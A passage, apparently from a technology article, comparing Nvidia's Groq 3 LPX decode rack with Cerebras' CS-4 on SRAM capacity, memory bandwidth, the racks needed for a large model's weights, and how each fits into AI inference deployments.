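Nvidia also has a decode system. Cerebras' *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026) puts the price of Nvidia's deal for Groq, another maker of SRAM-based processors, at $20 billion. The resulting rack, the Groq 3 LPX, has 256 small processors with about 128 GB of SRAM in total, almost the same as the 132 GB in a CS-4. Their combined memory bandwidth is about 40 PB/s, a little under a third of the CS-4's.

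Either system would need about 12 racks to hold all of Kimi K3's weights. One layer fits on a wafer but would have to be split across more than 30 Groq processors, which exchange data over links between chips. Nvidia intends the LPX to work alongside its GPUs during decode, with the GPUs keeping the KV cache and handling attention. The LPX therefore doesn't need to reserve SRAM for long conversations, as the wafers do in Chieng's layout, but generating each token requires repeated exchanges between the LPX and GPU racks.

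Futurum considers Nvidia's ability to sell prefill, decode and networking equipment in one order an advantage. A customer who chooses the CS-4 for decode has to combine products from at least two companies, even when Nvidia supplies the GPUs.
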